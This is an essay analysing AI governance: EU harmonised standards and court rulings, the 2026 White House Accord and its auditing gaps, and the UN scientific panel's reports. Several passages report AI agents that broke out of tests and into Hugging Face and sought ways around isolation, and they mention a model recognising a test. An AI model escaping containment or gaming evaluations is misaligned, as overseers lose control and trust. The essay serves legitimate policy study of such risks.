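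I would give that defence a good deal of weight for methods of measurement and much less for the level of risk.

 

A standards committee's consensus covers only the people who take part. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons uses the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term "subpolitics" for bodies like these, where specialists settle political differences using shared methods and standards of evidence. Most people lack the qualifications to join them. The specialists also take the use of AI as given, so a standard can specify how to test a child protection tool but not whether social workers should have one. Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that democratic decisions take substantial resources and that the public need not guide every technical choice. This would allow the committee to define the measures while the Commission and member states set the acceptable level for the most serious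 harms.

### Two rulings on standards as law

The EU's Court of Justice has brought these standards closer to ordinary law. In the first case, the building firm James Elliott had used crushed stone from the supplier Irish Asphalt in a Dublin youth centre. Pyrite made the stone swell, and repairs cost about €1.5 million. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret it. In 2016 the EU court ruled that it could, because although a private association had written the standard, the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and published the reference that gave it legal effects. The court added that the standard did not bind the Irish judges when they decided whether the supplier had broken its contract.

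A company or an individual can therefore get a judge to say what an AI standard means. The ruling did not settle whether someone harmed by a weak standard could have it annulled, which would be a stronger form of control.

The second case was about who may read the standards. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused because the standards bodies hold the copyright and sell the texts. In March 2024 the court ruled that an overriding public interest required disclosure, since people need to find out what the law requires of a product. It did not abolish the copyright. Under this ruling, a rejected job applicant should be able to read the standard behind a hiring tool. But a finished text does not show which company proposed a clause or what the committee turned down.

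### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

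- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the reports.

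The accord includes choices about which harms matter. It names attacks and weapons but not discrimination or manipulation, although the phrase "areas like" lets a company add them. It sets no level of acceptable risk. The outside auditor has to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company designs a filter to stop half of all dangerous requests and the filter does so, an auditor can truthfully report that it is operating as intended.

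The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them and names the task force's chair as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

| What each company has agreed to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
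| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| An announced plan, with dates, for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by the independent board committee (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the signatories had committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". The White House named no outside group to write them, so the companies apparently write these standards themselves, separately or together. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, published a voluntary AI risk framework in 2023 and could have drafted a common minimum, but it has no role in the published commitments.

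The dates are also in an odd order, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor may therefore agree to a scope and a fee without knowing what to audit against. An auditor hired early could help improve the standards, but would then be checking its own advice. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

### Who may audit

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. A company might hire a firm that helped to design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main dangers. Customers could then mistake a narrow favourable report for a general endorsement. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure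 of commercial ties, and reports that state what the auditor did not examine. The accord's text does have these gaps, though Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would probably benefit from such rules.

Qualifications are partly a technical question. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls and records. Neither skill replaces the other, because an accountant might not notice that a model had recognised a test, and a machine learning researcher might not notice that a manager had quietly changed a procedure.

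Deciding how independent an auditor must be is a value choice, because nearly every auditor who knows enough has some tie to the industry. METR took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI but accepted free use of the company's models, so a strict rule might exclude it. A loose rule would admit firms that hope to sell other services to the companies they audit. Financial auditing had the same problem, and after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board in 2002 to set standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspect their work. Congress also barred those auditors from selling their clients many kinds of consulting. The accord borrows the outside auditor and the independent board committee from that system, but not the public body that checks the auditors.

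### The argument for voluntary commitments

The administration argues that binding limits would slow an industry in which the United States leads China. On the day of the signing, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI, which he expects to outdo the industrial revolution (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also said that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He expects the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with any misuse of the models. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

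The argument from speed is the best of these. Legislators who wrote detailed rules in 2024 would not have foreseen agents that break out of a test, and the accord addresses that danger directly. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. The argument from complexity is weaker, because complexity is a reason to give outsiders better access and more time, and the accord itself relies on outside auditors.

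The signatories disagree about what the accord will lead to. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility. If Amodei is right, the companies' January standards could become the first draft of a federal law, and whoever writes them will have started before Congress.

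Critics doubt that the promises will hold. Computer scientist Robin Jia told Rugaber and colleagues that the leading labs' intentions have to match the public's interest, and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation because the public suffers the consequences of the companies' race. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

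### The committee and the accord compared

The accord is much faster. Its minimum standards are due four months after the signing, while the EU's first high-risk duties will begin more than four and a half years after the Commission's request. Some of that difference comes from how little the accord requires, since a company can write an internal standard in a month if no one else has to agree to it.

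The European process is slow partly because it is more open. Outsiders can comment on a draft, and since 2024 they have had a right to see the final text. None of the accord's four commitments requires a company to publish its standards or its auditor's findings. The administration has also been secretive about a separate framework, under which the government reviews advanced models before release. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to publish that framework and develop it transparently.

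Accountability differs even more. A European standard has legal effect only after the Commission accepts it, courts can interpret it, and national authorities can act against a company that breaks the underlying duty. Under the accord, a company answers to its own board and depends on the president's goodwill. Trump has suggested a board of about ten people to oversee the companies, but The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he named no members. It also reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. This does not show that donations affected the terms, but an overseer made independent by statute would be less open to that suspicion. State law might provide some enforcement, because a company's January standards would become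 enforceable in California if the company included them in its published safety framework.

Neither arrangement guarantees independent scientists a role. Researchers on the European committee can challenge a weak test before it becomes a standard, though they are outnumbered and nobody has to publish the evidence behind a clause. Under the accord, the company mainly hires scientists as evaluators, after it has decided what its controls should achieve.

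## The UN scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to report on the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts. Scientists have the last word on the panel's assessments, whereas neither the European committees nor the White House accord gives them the last word on a text. UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as scientific, not regulatory. The panel is separate from the EU's Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office.

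### Forty members and their mandate

The idea for the panel came from an advisory body that UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in 2023, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Under its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel is to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary. The resolution also excludes military AI, so governments made one large choice about which harms the panel would study before any scientist had joined.

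Negotiators tightened the resolution before the UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote. A June 2025 draft only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The final version requires disclosure and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or from the same employer. It also requires donors' contributions to be public, which matters because companies may help pay for the panel.

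After three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, Guterres proposed 40 of them for the panel. Minkara notes that the members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who had led the drafting of part of the EU Code, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel peace laureate.

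The General Assembly voted to appoint the members in February 2026, over American objections. The Inquirer quotes Lovelace, who spoke for the United States, as saying that it would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. This objection is weak, because the panel has no authority over AI and no government can change its text. Lovelace also complained that the selection had not been transparent, which is a stronger objection. The resolution called for published selection criteria, but it did not require Guterres to explain why these 40 people met them better than the other 2,560.

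### An earlier report with the same method

Bengio had already tried out much of this method. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a series of scientific reports on general-purpose AI and made him its chair. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the latest edition, came out in February and had more than 100 contributors. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content.

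The UN panel also reviews existing research and controls its own text. Bengio's earlier report covers capabilities, risks and safety, while the panel also assesses what AI does for farming, schools and hospitals. Its members come from more of the world. The panel cites the earlier report for several of its main points, including the "evidence dilemma", which is that policymakers need evidence to act but may have to wait for it until acting is too late. The appearance of that argument in both reports is therefore not independent confirmation of it.

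### What the panel took from the climate panel

Like the IPCC, the panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do. But it must report every year, while the IPCC reports every six or seven years, and it can publish briefs between reports after a lighter scientific review. The largest difference is that governments do not meet in plenary to set the panel's procedures or approve its summary line by line, as they do for the IPCC.

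Governments disagreed about how much independence the panel should have. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and a loose link through which they could give guidance on administration and governance. He says developed countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Each side had a reasonable case. A government with few AI researchers may think that experts from richer countries will dominate a fully independent panel, but a government that can guide the panel's administration can also put pressure on its authors.

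Governments did not settle how the panel should work. Oweke writes that they adopted a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed principles, so the resolution does not establish who decides the rules on drafting, voting or conflicts of interest. Governments also wanted to keep the UN's own agencies at a distance. They declined to give the secretariat to the UN's digital technology office alone and turned to a group of agencies instead. The digital technology office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, but it does not direct the scientific work.

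Nearly all the negotiators wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, yet four of its 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company. The resolution allows at most two members per employer, but it does not limit the total from the industry or require members to withdraw from discussions that affect their employers. People who build these systems know things that outsiders don't. The panel's first report also criticised the industry on a sensitive point, that companies largely design their own safety evaluations, which suggests that the four members did not protect their employers on at least that issue. Publishing every member's declaration of interests would let outsiders check for conflicts of interest in the rest of the panel's work.

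### Findings, judgments and recommendations

The panel first met in March 2026. On 1 July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report, and on 21 September its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief examines how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face. The panel issued a press release with it, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Readers can use these texts to check whether the panel remained "non-prescriptive".

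| Statement | Where it appears | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, rose from 19 to 88 per cent in little more than a year | Preliminary report | Finding |
| The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | Preliminary report | Finding |
| Power "is dangerously concentrated" | Preliminary report | Judgment |
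| Guardrails "are needed" to prevent inadvertent clinical use of general-purpose AI | Preliminary report | Recommendation |
| "The most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture" | Preliminary report | Recommendation |
| No human directed the individual steps of the agents' activity | Panel's summary of the brief | Finding |
| "The traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" | Press release | Judgment |
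| "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones" | A member, in the press release | Recommendation |

The preliminary report states that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions. This is a finding, but it becomes a reason to act only once somebody has decided how much assurance short of a guarantee is enough.

Another passage compares two studies of employment. American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 per cent, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The passage presents this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the claim reads like a finding and is closer to a judgment, because one figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs and some of the gap could come from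 what the researchers measured.

The recommendations are the clearest problem, because the panel's mandate rules them out. The panel could have kept most of the content by making it conditional, as climate scientists do. For example, it could have estimated how often chatbots give dangerous medical advice and how much a particular safeguard reduces that rate, then left health ministers to decide whether to require the safeguard. The suggestion that the UN would be "one promising option" for hosting talks between developers, governments and scientists deserves particular caution, because the UN created the panel.

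The panel did much better at stating what it does not know. A section on evidence gaps lists questions the panel cannot yet answer confidently, including whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy and how much AI raises the risk of deliberately created pandemics.

The brief stays closer to the mandate than the report does. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it presents practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. But on the day it came out, Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a republished UN News story, presented those options as a call for action.

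Something similar had happened in July, at the launch of the preliminary report. The report described the evidence dilemma as a difficulty for governments, but UN News reports that Guterres said at the launch, "my message to governments is simple: do not wait". Ressa, a co-chair of the panel, said that the risks were "too high", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Whether to act early or wait is a question of inductive risk, and a Secretary-General may urge governments to answer it one way. When a co-chair does so, readers can easily mistake a personal judgment about acceptable risk for a finding by 40 scientists.

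### Is the definition of AI political?

The report's opening pages describe AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and that learn from experience in the form of data. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that this wording takes a political position. Salvaggio traces how official definitions came to leave people out. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems that somebody had designed, but its 2023 revision dropped both. The EU's AI Act restored the word "designed", and the UN panel then omitted it, along with any mention of objectives. Salvaggio thinks that leaving developers out of the definition makes it easier for policymakers to overlook who is responsible, and that calling data "experience" makes software sound like a person.

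One technical argument for dropping "human-defined" is that developers train today's models instead of specifying each goal, so a model can end up pursuing something nobody chose. A law limited to systems with human-defined objectives might miss those models. A definition of AI also doesn't have to assign responsibility, because a law can do that separately, as the AI Act does when it puts duties on providers. The rest of the report does address the role of companies. It says that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and Salvaggio quotes with approval its statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm.

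None of this explains why the panel left out "designed". The EU's definition shows that the word is compatible with implicit objectives, and including it would not exclude any system that people are worried about. Salvaggio seems right that the choice was not neutral, though the effect is probably smaller than his title suggests. The climate authors' choice of income groups in 2014 was similar.

### Misaligned agents or careless companies

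The September brief met a similar objection. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the panel chose this incident for its first brief and treated it mainly as a failure of alignment. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, given a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and no enforcement of the rules. They would have started with the company's legal liability, which does not depend on contested forecasts of catastrophe. They also object to language that gives agents motives, such as the brief's statement that some agents "willingly took the risk" of receiving no reward so that the group would benefit.

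The critics' complaint about language is partly fair. The brief warns that words like "seek" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but a log of an agent's output cannot support the word "willingly". Their complaint about responsibility is weaker. The same warning, which they quote, attributes the behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The brief also discusses civil liability, noting that courts would have to work out what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care.

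Both explanations can be true. OpenAI could have isolated its agents better, and its training could also have produced agents that look for ways around isolation. The press release accepts poor isolation as the immediate lesson but calls the training problem "more insidious and grave". That ranking is a judgment, and it affects who should act. Courts and existing safety law can help considerably if poor security is the main problem, but if the main problem is training, a company could follow every security rule and still produce a dangerous agent.

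### Speed without approval

The panel produced its report four months after its first meeting. The brief came out about two months after the break-in, while companies and regulators were still deciding how to respond.

The report also probably would not have survived line-by-line approval intact. It cites a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to governments that controlled the media more tightly. Under a consensus rule, any one of those governments could have blocked the sentence. The independent panel still showed some diplomatic caution. The report's passage on elections describes a court annulling a presidential vote after digital interference, but names the country, Romania, only in a footnote.

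The speed made the report less accurate. According to the body of the report, roughly 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary changed this to "over 60%" of jobs, gave the starting year as 1945, and did not mention the United States. Delegates arguing over every line would probably have caught these errors, but so would one more careful round of expert review, without giving anyone a veto.

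The more serious drawback is that governments have not committed to anything in the text. Even the panel's members affirm only a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Any government can dismiss the report as the opinion of 40 people, which is harder to do with an IPCC summary.

The UN resolution does not ask governments to adopt the panel's findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was scheduled for Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It has the panel present its work there and the meeting's two co-chairs write a summary. Governments had less than a week to read the report before the meeting. The formal negotiation comes with the second Dialogue, in New York, when the co-chairs have to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page dates that meeting to May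 2027.

This sequence has an advantage over the climate panel's because governments will bargain over their own text and can disagree about what to do without rewriting the scientists' findings. But they could also agree on a text that ignores those findings. Inviting governments to comment publicly on each of the panel's drafts, and requiring the panel to respond, could reduce that risk. The panel's members would still decide the final wording.

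Governments keep one form of control over the panel. The General Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel's mandate when it reviews its wider agreement on digital technology, in the session that begins in September 2027. No government can delete a sentence from the panel's reports before then, but the members know that the governments they write about will decide whether the panel continues.
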